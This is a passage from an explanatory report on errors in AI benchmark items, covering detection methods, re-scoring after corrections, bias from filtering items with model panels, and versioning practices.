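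Precision for online copies was 86%. The published F1 score of 0.68, which combines precision and recall, implies a recall of about 56%. Google's search API returns fewer pages than its public website, so the judge never received some of the copies that people had found.

Balepur and colleagues then ran ten models on 12 benchmarks. Averaged across the benchmarks, accuracy was 75% on items with at least two writing errors and 84% on the others. It was 73% on items with shortcuts and 77% on those without. It was 78% on items with copies online and 76% on the rest. In MMLU, the gap between items with and without online copies was larger, at ten points.

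These comparisons don't prove that bad writing caused the wrong answers, because hard questions may need longer stems and more complicated options, which break more of the rules. Many violations are also harmless. A question can contain "not" or list its numbers out of order and still have one clear answer. In seven of the 12 benchmarks, the toolkit found at least two violations in over 90% of the items, so deleting those items would leave less than 10% of each benchmark.

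None of *BenchMarker*'s 19 rules checks whether the key is right. *BenchMarker* found that MMLU items broke 12% of the rules on average, and the figure was the same for MMLU-Redux, which experts had checked for wrong keys. The toolkit is more useful for checking how a revision affects the options. It found more than one correct answer in 10% of MMLU items and 22% of MMLU Pro items. In one of the flagged MMLU Pro items, the key is "zero", and a model had added "does not change" as a distractor.

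The 19 rules also make the tool expensive, because each needs its own model call. Checking all of MMLU would take about 267,000 calls.

### Asking a model to check the key

A more direct approach is to give a judge the answer key and ask whether it is right. Gema and colleagues tried this with four models from 2024. When Claude 3 Opus could read passages retrieved from a search collection, it found 84% of the errors that the human experts had marked. But its F1 score was only 0.28, which implies that roughly five out of six flags were false alarms. Without the retrieved passages, its recall was at most 49%.

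Newer judges have not been tested against expert labels in the same way, but auditors now use them with better safeguards. In the medical audit in *From Small to Large*, Claude Opus 5.5 judged 612 questions without seeing any model's answers, and had to choose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, then re-examined all 136 questions it flagged and agreed with 125 of the flags.

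In this audit, reviewers upheld 60 flags among the 445 questions on which the leading models disagreed, and a check requiring unanimity would have missed them all. Only four were for wrong keys and two for outdated ones, while 15 were for an equally defensible alternative and 39 for ambiguity or other flaws. Ambiguity tends to split models between answers, so a method that requires them to agree won't find it.

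Two reviewers can share the same gap in medical knowledge, so the second reviewer's agreement doesn't measure precision. Builders also can't apply the flag rate from a selected set of items to the whole benchmark. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) reports that an auditing model disputed the keys of 93 of 827 screened MMLU Pro items, or 11.2%. Among the items the study then used, the auditor accepted 94% of the keys for questions classed as known to the tested model but only 79% for borderline ones. Wrong keys may make questions look borderline, but the auditor may also make more mistakes on hard questions.

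### Estimating how many errors remain

None of the automatic methods here had both high precision and high recall, and they miss different items. Benchmark builders can therefore combine the items flagged by each method and have an expert read them all. They can then correct wrong keys, but items with several defensible answers usually need to be reworded or removed.

The builder should also have the expert read a random sample of unflagged items to estimate how many bad items the methods missed. Suppose several methods flag 500 of 10,000 items, and the expert confirms that 400 are bad. The expert then reads 300 of the other 9,500 and finds that six (2%) are bad. That rate suggests about 190 missed items and a recall of 400 ÷ 590, or 68%.

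The estimate is rough. Six errors in 300 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.7% to 4.3%, so recall could be anywhere between about 50% and 85%. The sample also lets an expert find wrong keys that models agree with. The flags would usually miss these, because most flags depend on models disagreeing with the key.

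## How scores moved when benchmarks were corrected

Several teams have re-scored models after deleting or repairing faulty items. Average scores usually rose, by a fraction of a point to more than 30 points, but model rankings often changed little. The table lists five cases. FrontierMath is a set of research-level mathematics problems. In SWE-Bench Pro, a model changes real software and hidden tests check the result.

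| Test | Items at fault | Correction | Score before | Score after | Order of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU virology | 57% | Deleted | 58% (mean of ten models) | 91% | Changed, but only three questions separate the ten |
| GSM8K, sample of 300 | 9% | 26 deleted, 1 given a new key | 96.6% (mean of 24 models) | 98.1% | One large jump in a separate analysis |
| Four medical tests | 4.1% | Deleted | 86.8% (two tied models) | 89.9% and 89.6% | One tie broken |
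| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 38% | 12 repaired, 7 deleted | About 35% (GPT-5.5) | About 72.5% | Similar |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 27–34% | None | 80.3% (best pass rate) | No new scores | Unknown |

### MMLU's worst subjects

Gema and colleagues compared ten models in five error-prone MMLU subjects, first on all questions and then only on those their experts had judged sound. They removed the faulty questions without correcting any answer keys. In virology, the mean score rose by more than 32 points. For removal alone to raise the mean that much, the models must have matched the key on only about a third of the faulty virology questions, not much more often than by guessing.

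In the paper's most striking result, Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, rose from 16th to first in virology, but the two ranks are based on different sets of models. The earlier ranks come from HELM, a public leaderboard, and go as low as 56th, while the later ones cover only the ten models in the comparison. The next table ranks the same ten models both times.

| Subject | Model | All questions | Rank | Sound questions | Rank |
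|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 8th | 93% | 1st (tied) |
| College chemistry | Qwen2 72B | 65% | 1st | 68% | 8th |
| College chemistry | GPT-4 Turbo | 53% | 10th | 76% | 1st (tied) |
| Professional law | Qwen2 72B | 66% | 9th | 74% | 2nd |
| Human sexuality | GPT-4 | 91% | 2nd (tied) | 43% | 10th |
| Human sexuality | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37% | 10th | 94% | 6th (tied) |

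These large moves are weak evidence that wrong answer keys had obscured the models' true order. Only 43 virology questions remained. The four models that tied for first got 40 right, and the model in last place got 37. In college chemistry, where more than 20% of the questions were faulty, fewer than 80 remained. A score of 70% on 80 questions has a standard error of about five points, so the eight-point gap between Qwen2 and the leaders could easily be due to chance.

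In professional law, the mean score barely changed (69.3% before correction and 68.9% after), but Qwen2 still climbed seven places. Small samples or differences between the two runs could change a model's rank that much even without errors in the answer keys.

Deleting questions can't explain the human sexuality results. For GPT-4 to fall from 91% to 43%, the experts would have had to remove at least 84% of the questions, even if the model had matched the answer key on every one of them. Gemini's rise would have required removing at least 61%. Even virology, the worst subject in MMLU, lost only 57%. Something else must have differed between the two sets of scores. A model or a content filter may have refused many questions about sex in one run but not in the other. Gema and colleagues cite GPT-4's fall as a sign of how much MMLU's errors matter, but it is better evidence that evaluators should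 compare the same run before and after a correction.

In professional law and formal logic, models did about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, and sometimes better. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the faulty items, which is plausible for those with wrong keys. Another, simpler explanation for law is that a question can be faulty because it doesn't say that it assumes US law, and a model that makes the same assumption will still match the key.

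Across all of MMLU the effect must be much smaller than in virology, because an estimated 6.49% of questions are faulty. Deleting them could not change any model's score by more than 6.5 points. A model that answered 90% of sound questions and a third of faulty ones correctly would gain about 3.7 points.

### DeepSeek-R1's jump on GSM8K

The largest change of rank in these cases was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, ranked third from the bottom before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterwards.

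An earlier review had judged 88 of the 997 questions invalid. Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work gives an error rate "as high as 5%", but 88 out of 997 is 8.8%. Deleting those questions could raise a model's score by at most 8.8 points. A gain that large would be enough to move a model from last to first in a group of strong models separated by a point or two. This would be much less likely in a larger group, such as the 90 models that Truong and colleagues used for their statistics, unless most of them had very similar scores.

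Faulty grading probably explains much of the jump. The program that graded GSM8K answers on HELM took the last number in a response as the answer and required it to match the key exactly, so it rejected "15.0" when the key was "15". If a model finished by restating a number from the question, the program graded that number instead. Such faults accounted for nearly all the invalid questions Truong and colleagues found among the first 100.

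A fault like this can sharply lower a single model's score, because it depends on how the model writes its answers, not on whether it can solve the problem. Deleting the 88 questions would not have fixed it, because that list covers only ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. DeepSeek-R1's second place therefore probably reflects better grading as well as better questions.

Results from another team support this reading. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* tested 24 models on 274 cleaned GSM8K questions with its own grading. DeepSeek-R1 missed one question, tying OpenAI's o3-mini for the fewest errors. But scores near the top were very close, with 13 models missing four questions or fewer and each question worth less than 0.4 percentage points.

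### Platinum versions of older tests

The 274 questions belong to a larger project in which the same team cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks. The team called the results platinum benchmarks, meaning tests with so few errors that a perfect score should be possible. Reviewers corrected a question's recorded answer if that was the only error, and deleted the question if it was contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. The accuracies below are calculated from the average number of errors per model.

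| Benchmark | Task | Questions | Deleted | New key | Mean accuracy before | Mean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 | Reading | 250 | 86 | 4 | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| HotpotQA | Reading | 250 | 66 | 6 | 89.4% | 98.8% |
| DROP | Reading | 250 | 41 | 6 | 88.6% | 96.8% |
| TabFact | Reading tables | 200 | 27 | 3 | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| SVAMP | Simple arithmetic | 300 | 27 | 3 | 93.7% | 98.4% |
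| GSM8K | Word problems | 300 | 26 | 1 | 96.6% | 98.1% |
| Winograd | What a pronoun refers to | 200 | 5 | 0 | 91.7% | 92.3% |
| MMLU high-school maths | Multiple choice | 270 | 2 | 0 | 92.4% | 92.7% |

The difference arises because the models had already matched the answer key on about 22 of the 27 faulty questions in GSM8K, but on only about half of the 30 in SVAMP. One faulty GSM8K problem mentions ten cattle stalls and later twenty, but a model can still give the key's answer if it uses the same number as the key.

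The reading tests had the most faults. SQuAD2.0 includes questions meant to be unanswerable from the passage, and crowd workers sometimes wrote these by spoiling a good question, as in "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" Part of the gain on these tests also came from acceptable answers that the reviewers added because the original keys had left them out.

The method also favours higher scores. Reviewers read a question only if at least one model had missed it, so they never saw faulty questions on which every model agreed with the key. Deleting those would have lowered the scores. The averages also can't show whether individual models changed rank.

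Cleaning made the models' real mistakes much easier to find. On the original SVAMP sample, someone reading through a typical model's errors would have met about three faulty questions for every real mistake. With those gone, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* identified two patterns and confirmed both on newly written questions:

- Three models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, nearly always named the first of two events when the question asked which happened second. They failed more than 85% of the new examples. Gemini sometimes stated the correct order and then gave the wrong event anyway.
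- An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rounded up when a division had already come out even. It worked out that 4,422 students in buses of six need 737 buses, then answered 738. It made this error 20% of the time when the right answer was a prime number.

Differences between models were also clearer on the cleaned tests than in the old scores. On high-school mathematics, where only two questions were faulty, the seven reasoning models missed between one and five questions and the others missed between six and 62. But o3-mini missed only two of the mathematics questions and 35 of the 164 cleaned SQuAD2.0 questions, more than any other model missed on SQuAD2.0. All these models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the patterns may not apply to current ones.

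Corrections can also be wrong. The platinum mathematics questions share 100 items with MMLU-Redux, and the two teams agreed on 99. On the remaining item, an MMLU-Redux expert had changed a correct answer key to an incorrect one.

### A medical audit that broke one tie

The medical audit in *From Small to Large* is the clearest example of a correction that left a ranking almost unchanged. Two language models reviewed 3,076 questions from four tests and rejected 125. Deleting those questions raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three percentage points. The only change in order was that DeepSeek V4 Flash moved ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, after the two had tied at 86.83%.

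The published percentages are precise enough to recover the counts behind that change:

| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Correct out of all 3,076 | 2,671 | 2,671 |
| Correct out of the 2,951 kept | 2,652 | 2,643 |
| Keys matched among the 125 deleted | 19 | 28 |
| Accuracy after deletion | 89.87% | 89.56% |

V4 Pro had matched nine more of the disputed keys than V4 Flash, and losing those matches put it 0.31 points behind. This isn't good evidence that V4 Flash has more medical knowledge, because the 95% confidence intervals of the four leading models overlap on all four tests.

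All twelve models had missed the same 65 of the 125 deleted questions. Removing those 65 multiplies every score by the same factor, 3,076 ÷ 3,011, so it cannot change the ranking. For the two DeepSeek models, it accounts for 1.9 points of the gain. Only the other 60 deleted questions, 2% of the test, could have changed the ranking.

Some of the 125 deleted questions could have been fixed instead. The reviewers judged 22 answer keys wrong and three outdated, and an expert could correct these. In another 37 questions, the key was right but a second answer was equally defensible, so a model that matched the key had made no mistake. Those questions could have stayed in the test if both answers were accepted. The remaining 63 were ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

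The audit probably missed some faulty keys. It covered the questions that every model got wrong, those on which the four leading models disagreed, and a random 60 of the 1,448 that every model answered correctly. It left out questions on which the four leading models agreed on an answer other than the key while a weaker model matched the key. If the key is wrong, the weaker model gains an undeserved point, so these questions are among the most likely to contain an error that affects the ranking.

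### FrontierMath: large gains, similar order

FrontierMath had a far higher error rate. The research institute Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems and released a new version on 12 June 2026, documented in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Mathematicians had written and vetted the original problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) |
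|---|---|---|
| Problems before | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems after | 295 | 43 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports higher scores for all models and similar rankings after the benchmark was corrected. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, led the corrected version with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. If none of the faulty problems was solvable as recorded, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 57% on Tiers 1–3 and 62% on Tier 4 of the old version.

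*FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the digital agency Digital Applied, puts GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one. This gain is slightly larger than the correction alone could produce. A score of 35% on 50 problems means about 17 or 18 solved. If GPT-5.5 had failed all 19 faulty problems and then solved all 12 repaired ones, it would have reached about 69%. Leaving out the two public problems, which Epoch AI normally excludes from its scores, raises the limit to about 71%. A fresh run or different settings may account for the rest.

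Even so, a gain anywhere near the limit means that GPT-5.5 had matched almost none of the faulty answers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so its models might have learned the recorded answers. A model that had done so would have matched the wrong ones too, and would have lost those points when Epoch AI corrected them.

The answer format helps to explain why the models stayed in the same order. FrontierMath isn't multiple choice. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a large number or a formula. It is very unlikely to match an incorrect answer key by luck, so every model scores zero on a faulty problem. If two models can solve 80% and 60% of sound problems, and 38% of the problems are faulty, they score 49.6% and 37.2%. The errors cut the gap from 20 points to 12.4, but the better model still leads.

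### SWE-Bench Pro: faults in both directions

Coding benchmarks have the same problem, except that their answer key is a set of hidden tests the model's code must pass. In July 2026 OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4%). Five software engineers also reviewed every flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1% of the 731). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken overall.

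Some faults make a task too hard, such as a hidden test that requires a detail missing from the instructions, or instructions that point towards the wrong behaviour. Other faults make a task too easy, because the tests don't check the whole feature and incomplete code can pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review did so in 4.1%.

OpenAI did not publish new scores for the sound tasks alone. On the full benchmark, the best pass rate was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. Only 482 to 531 tasks were sound, depending on the review, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests could explain some of those passes. The model may also have guessed what the original programmers did, or remembered their code from its training data.

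The same model's pass rate on sound tasks could be anywhere from about 70% to 100%, so deleting the broken tasks could raise or lower its score. The ranking of models is just as uncertain, because a model that has memorized the original code has an advantage on tests that require details the task doesn't state.

OpenAI uses results like these in deployment and safety decisions, including decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. The company warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe enough to release. A test that rejects working code is especially worrying because it could make a model look less capable than it is and lead a developer to choose safeguards that are too weak.

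The audit also led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) had recommended it as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, an older test that was itself an attempt to fix faults in an earlier benchmark.

### GPQA Diamond: too close to call

On some tests, the leading models' scores are so close that correcting the answer key for one or two questions could change their order. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists scores on the graduate-level science test as of 1 September 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol 95.20% and Grok 4.6 94.70%. The test has 198 questions, so the leader missed nine, and less than two questions separated first place from third.

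The leading model missed nine of the test's 198 questions, so at most nine answer keys can be wrong, assuming the model didn't match any wrong keys. The statistical audit by Land and Bikel flagged six of the 165 questions it covered. If all six keys were wrong and the remaining questions had wrong keys at the same rate, about seven of the 198 keys would be wrong, and only about two of the model's nine misses would be real mistakes. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated.

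### When correction changes the order

A correction changes only the level of scores when the faulty items lower every model's score by about the same amount. The clearest example is the 65 medical questions that nobody answered as the key required. FrontierMath comes close, because models rarely match a wrong answer to an open-ended problem. In both cases, the share of faulty items determines how far scores rise but has little effect on which model leads.

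When one model matches more of the faulty keys than another, the share of faulty items limits how large a lead a correction can overturn. In the medical audit, V4 Pro matched 7.2 percentage points more of the deleted keys than V4 Flash, but those keys were only 4.1% of the test, so an advantage of that size could hide a true lead of at most 0.3 points. If 38% of the items were faulty, as in FrontierMath's Tier 4, the same advantage could hide a lead of 4.4 points.

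Grading faults can distort a ranking more than most wrong answer keys, because they can penalise one model on many questions for how it writes its answers. DeepSeek-R1's move on GSM8K is probably an example. When a strong model ranks near the bottom on an easy test, evaluators should therefore read its rejected answers before auditing the questions.

Some changes in the models' ranking mean very little. Deleting more than half of the 100 sampled virology questions left too few to rank ten similar models, although the corrected scores are a better measure of the models' accuracy in the subject.

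## Filtering items by model answers, and comparing scores across versions

Auditors often look first at the questions that models get wrong, because these are more likely to be faulty. But deleting a question because models got it wrong is circular, since the models' answers then determine which questions they are scored on.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, a model answers 900 correctly, and every model misses the same 50. Suppose also that an expert would find 25 of those 50 broken and the other 25 sound but hard.

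| What the builder deletes | Items left | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 90.0% |
| The 25 broken items | 975 | 92.3% |
| All 50 items | 950 | 94.7% |

The fair score is 92.3%, or 900 correct answers on 975 sound items. Deleting all 50 items raises the score to 94.7% because it also removes 25 sound questions that the model couldn't answer. The current models stay in the same order, but a better model loses its advantage. A new model that correctly answers the same 900 questions and the 25 hard ones scores 94.9% on the sound items, compared with 92.3% for the current model, but the two tie on the 950-item version.

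### Excluding items before or after the models answer

After removing duplicates and having an education expert review their Chilean exam questions, Lelièvre and colleagues ran 36 models on them. About 10% of the questions were missed by most of the models (31 of 36), and some of these were missed by all of them. The team read these questions, found bad grammar, ambiguity and items with several right answers, and excluded the flawed ones. They don't say how many of these questions were sound, or whether the sound ones stayed in the test.

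Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.8% on the finished general test. If the team removed the whole tenth and Gemini had missed all of it, its score before the removal would have been 79.9%. When 31 models miss a question, five may still answer it correctly. If those five are the strongest models, the question is probably just hard, and deleting it takes a deserved point from each of them.

The reviewers in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* avoided the problem by choosing their seven exclusions before running any model. GPT-5 scored 79.9% on the remaining 433 questions. Its score on all 440 would have been between 78.6% and 80.2%, depending on its answers to the seven excluded questions. The study lists each excluded question by exam and number, so readers can check the decisions. However, reviewers without model answers can easily miss a wrong answer key that seems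 plausible.

A blind audit can use models' answers to select questions for review while leaving experts to judge the questions themselves. In *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 380 multiple-choice questions about bioengineering. They then mixed the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly with 20 that every model had answered correctly, and sent the shuffled list to subject experts without the models' results.

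| Experts' recommendation | 20 hardest questions | 20 easiest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 4 | 15 |
| Revise | 14 | 5 |
| Remove | 2 | 0 |

The questions that models widely failed were therefore worth reading, but deleting them automatically would have removed four sound questions and left five questionable ones that every model got right. "Revise" is also a weaker verdict than "broken", because the team sent a question back for revision whenever the experts were split.

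Ye and colleagues withheld the 21 questions that needed changes and recalculated every score on the other 359. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 90%. It had answered the five easy questions among the 21 correctly, so its score on all 380 must have been at least 86.3%, and withholding the 21 raised it by at most 3.7 points. However, 340 of the 380 questions had no blind review, and the reviewers came from the groups that had written the benchmark.

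### Filters that remove what models get right

Some builders do the opposite and delete easy questions to make room for better models at the top of the scale, as in *MMLU Pro*. This is also circular. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) shows the direction of the bias with a short argument.

Suppose a builder tests four models on each question and keeps the question only if fewer than two of them solve it. Model A's result affects the decision only when exactly one of the other three solves the question. If A solves it too, the builder removes it and A loses a correct answer. If A fails, the question stays and A gets it wrong. Including A among the four models can therefore never raise its score on the finished test, compared with replacing it with an outside model.

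Li measured this penalty by applying such filters to stored answers, using randomly drawn panels of models. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, voting lowered a model's score by 4.07 points with a panel of eight and by 0.39 points with a panel of 96. On MMLU, under the rule used for *MMLU Pro*, the penalty fell from 6.48 points with eight models to 1.03 with 64.

Filtering can lower the scores of models related to the voters, even if those models didn't vote themselves. When four of the eight BigCodeBench voters came from one model family, other members of that family scored 0.66 points lower than they did with a more varied panel, relative to similar models from unaffected families. Four of the eight models used for the *MMLU Pro* filter also came from one family, Llama 2. Li compared 154 models on the original MMLU and on the MMLU questions that *MMLU Pro* kept. The order clearly reversed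 in 36 of 11,781 pairs, and each time the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama 2. Most of the other changes in order involved models scoring close to chance. The comparison can't separate the effect of the filter from that of the expert review that followed it, but it gives little reason to doubt the order of strong models from other families.

If a benchmark's builders delete questions that most of a panel of models misses, a model on the panel can help remove a question by answering it wrong, so being on the panel can only help its score. The 36 models that Lelièvre and colleagues used for screening may therefore have a slight advantage over models tested later, although the team also read the questions, which limits this advantage.

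A filter built on a single model may not work for others. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes an attempt to remove shortcuts from a set of judicial exam questions by deleting those that one model could answer without seeing the question. The filter kept 67.8% of the questions, and the filtering model scored only 20.4% on them from the options alone. GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the selection, scored 51.5% on the same questions. The filtering model's low score resulted from the selection, so it was weak evidence that the shortcuts had gone.

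### SMART filtering

Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, set out a fuller method for shrinking old tests. They first delete exact duplicates and sections unlike the rest of the test, such as MMLU's questions on moral scenarios. Three filters then run independently of each other:

1. The easy filter finds questions that all seven of a panel of leading open models answer correctly with more than 80% confidence. It removes 90% of them and keeps a random tenth.
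2. The contamination filter removes questions that all seven models answer correctly, again with more than 80% confidence, when they have only the options.
3. The similarity filter groups questions with close embeddings and removes a random half of each group.

The second filter's name is misleading because a model can sometimes infer the answer from the options without having memorised the item, as experiments that hid the question have found.

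| | ARC | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before | 3,530 | 14,042 | 1,221 |
| Share that all seven models found easy | 64.4% | 35.0% | 27.6% |
| Questions after | 1,097 | 8,000 | 802 |
| Reduction | 68.9% | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2 72B, before and after | 93.9%, 83.0% | 84.1%, 74.3% | 88.5%, 84.5% |
| Agreement between the two rankings (Kendall's tau) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Correlation with Chatbot Arena, before and after | 0.783, 0.845 | 0.764, 0.776 | 0.666, 0.660 |

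The rankings cover 29 models, and a tau of 1 would mean an identical order. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Filtering brought scores noticeably closer to those votes on ARC, made little difference on MMLU, and moved scores very slightly further from them on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning.

Filtering mainly saves computing, since running a model on a third of the questions takes about a third as much. The wider gaps between models' scores are less useful than they look. A question that both models get right gives no evidence about which is better, so deleting it increases the gap and its standard error by almost the same factor. On ARC, Qwen2 72B's lead over Llama 3.1 70B grew from 0.5 to 1.1 points. The lead in number of questions fell from about 18 to 12, because the filters also removed some questions on which the models differed.

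Deleting easy questions also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. The first filter removes such a question only if all seven models confidently choose the answer that the key wrongly marks as correct, so nearly all of these questions remain. Gupta and colleagues tried to detect wrong keys but weren't satisfied with the results, and they warn that the share of errors may rise. An estimated 6.49% of MMLU questions are faulty. If all of them survived, they would make up 11.4% of the 8,000 questions that remain.

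### Selecting hard questions about everyday Taiwan

The second part of OpenTWBench covers food, transport rules, public figures and other topics that licensing exams leave out. Huang and colleagues ran seven open models on 2,665 usable questions and removed the 969 that all seven answered correctly. They published the remaining 1,696.

To test whether this selection was unfair to the models used to make it, the team repeated it without one model and then scored that model on the resulting set. The table gives the six published cases. The last column is the difference in size between the published set and the set chosen without that model.

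| Model | All 2,665 questions | Set chosen without it | Published set | Questions kept only because it missed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 17 |
| gemma-4-31B | 73.9% | 61.3% | 59.0% | 63 |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9% | 56.1% | 54.3% | 53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.1% | 56.3% | 53.1% | 97 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 54.2% | 51.8% | 74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.2% | 52.9% | 46.9% | 191 |

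Huang and colleagues put the drop for left-out models at 8 to 16 points, and the six cases range from 8.5 to 15.1. The selection preserves the ranking except in the third column, where Nemotron and Gemma-3 swap places, although Huang and colleagues conclude that it preserves the ranking everywhere. The two models differ by only 0.2 points in that column, and each score there comes from a slightly different set of questions.

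The published scores are still lower because the models voted on which questions to include. Every model scored lower on the published set than on the set chosen without its vote, by 0.8 to 6.0 points. Llama's score dropped the most because 191 questions, 11% of the published test, were included only because Llama answered them incorrectly.

The penalty can distort a comparison with a model that wasn't used in the selection, such as Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen trailed gemma-4 by 1.9 points on all 2,665 questions, but the two tied at 59.0% on the published set. That set includes 63 questions kept only because gemma-4 missed them. Without those questions, gemma-4 would lead again unless Qwen had missed all 63 too. Li recommends reporting the models used in the selection, and related models, separately from the rest.

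The difficulty level went out of date quickly. Huang and colleagues fixed the panel on 24 August 2026, when its scores ranged from 46.9% to 74.6%. They estimate that this range described the leading models for only about six weeks. On 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard scored above the range, and the best reached 91.6%. The test is still useful because its questions separate strong models from weak ones, but its difficulty should be reported with a date. The team also published each question's difficulty, so others can choose a harder subset without writing new questions.

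### Repairing items instead of deleting them

Repairing a question keeps its subject in the test, which is why Ye and colleagues plan to return 19 of their 21 withheld questions after revision. But editing can introduce new defects. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) recounts an experiment with *BenchMarker* in which three models rewrote TruthfulQA questions using a list of the flaws found in them. The share with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but *BenchMarker* found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions. Some of these may be false alarms, because the tool's judgments are imperfect, but the result is a good reason to audit repaired items again before scoring them.

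According to the same review, deleting items with writing errors changed model rankings more than deleting the same number of items at random. The cause could be the errors themselves or a different mix of topics and difficulty in the remaining items.

Rescoring models also takes more work when a builder repairs a question than when they delete it, because the models have to answer the edited question again. After a deletion, anyone with the models' saved answers can recalculate the results.

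| Change to the benchmark | What re-scoring requires |
|---|---|
| Delete an item | A record of which items each model got right |
| Correct a key or accept a second answer | The option or answer each model gave |
| Fix the program that reads answers | The full text of each response |
| Edit the stem or options, or restore missing context | A new run on those items |

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) describes errors in tests where models apply written rules to cases. In one set of tax questions, the reference program had skipped an instruction to replace negative amounts with zero. Correcting it changed 27 of 300 reference answers, and the researchers could re-score the old responses. In another set, the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. Fixing this raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage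 points for each of three models. But when a legal question lacked the tax rates needed to answer it, restoring them changed the task, so new responses were needed.

Only the edited items need a new run. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, changed the format of nine items in one release and reran all 25 models on those nine. With one answer per item, that takes 225 new answers, compared with 3,550 for the whole 142-item test. When it later corrected the answer key for an item on rheumatic fever, it re-scored the stored replies without rerunning any models. A model can't be rerun once its developer withdraws it, so a builder who expects to edit items should do it early.

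### Comparing scores from different versions

When two models are tested on different versions of a benchmark, the difference between their scores reflects changes to the test as well as differences between the models. Running the same model on both versions shows how much the corrections changed its score. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) does this for a test of AI agents on office tasks. GPT-4 scored 49% on the original version and 57% on the corrected one, so a newer model that scores 57% on the corrected version has only matched GPT-4, even though it appears eight points better than GPT-4's 2024 result.

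The fixes changed the wording or reference answer of 8% of the tasks and affected the grading of about 14% in all. Some models could have gained much less from them than GPT-4 did, so adding eight points to every other old score would be a mistake.

When a test has changed several times, evaluators can link the versions through shared items. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) needed such a link because it used a composite index that had three named versions and at least five other changes made without a new name. Across these unnamed changes, the same models' scores shifted by median ratios of 0.56 to 0.88. The study used item response theory to put models from 2024 to 2026 on one scale, treating each benchmark result as an item. GPT-4o helped link models across the period because it had results on 17 benchmarks from throughout it. The method works only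 if the shared items keep the same meaning, so repairing an item without announcing it would undermine the comparison.

Re-scoring old answers is also risky, because a different version of the grader can change scores and rankings. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes re-grading saved runs from an agent benchmark with different releases of its grading program. One release came with a warning that banking scores were no longer comparable, and re-grading reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 submissions. Another release changed the criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks without a warning about comparability. Applied to older runs, the new criteria flipped 77 of 800 results, moved models' scores by between −7 and +2.5 points, and reversed the order of two models. In a third case, re-grading telecom runs lowered four scores by 59 to 82 points without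 producing an error message. Leaderboard maintainers should therefore re-grade every entry or none, and read a few of the changed results before publishing them.

### What to publish, and what it costs

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, never edits a published release. It gives each correction a new version number and a file that identifies the exact tasks, code and system images, and it compares results only within one version. A multiple-choice test can do the same with little more than a version number on the data and beside every score. *AusClinBench* treats a score as comparable with scores from the same version, or from later versions that only added models.

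A builder should also publish the cleaning rules in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the set, and list each withdrawn item with the reason. If the builder used models to help choose the items, Li recommends naming the models and their families, stating the voting threshold and how ties were handled, and saying whether the scored answers are the same ones used in the vote.

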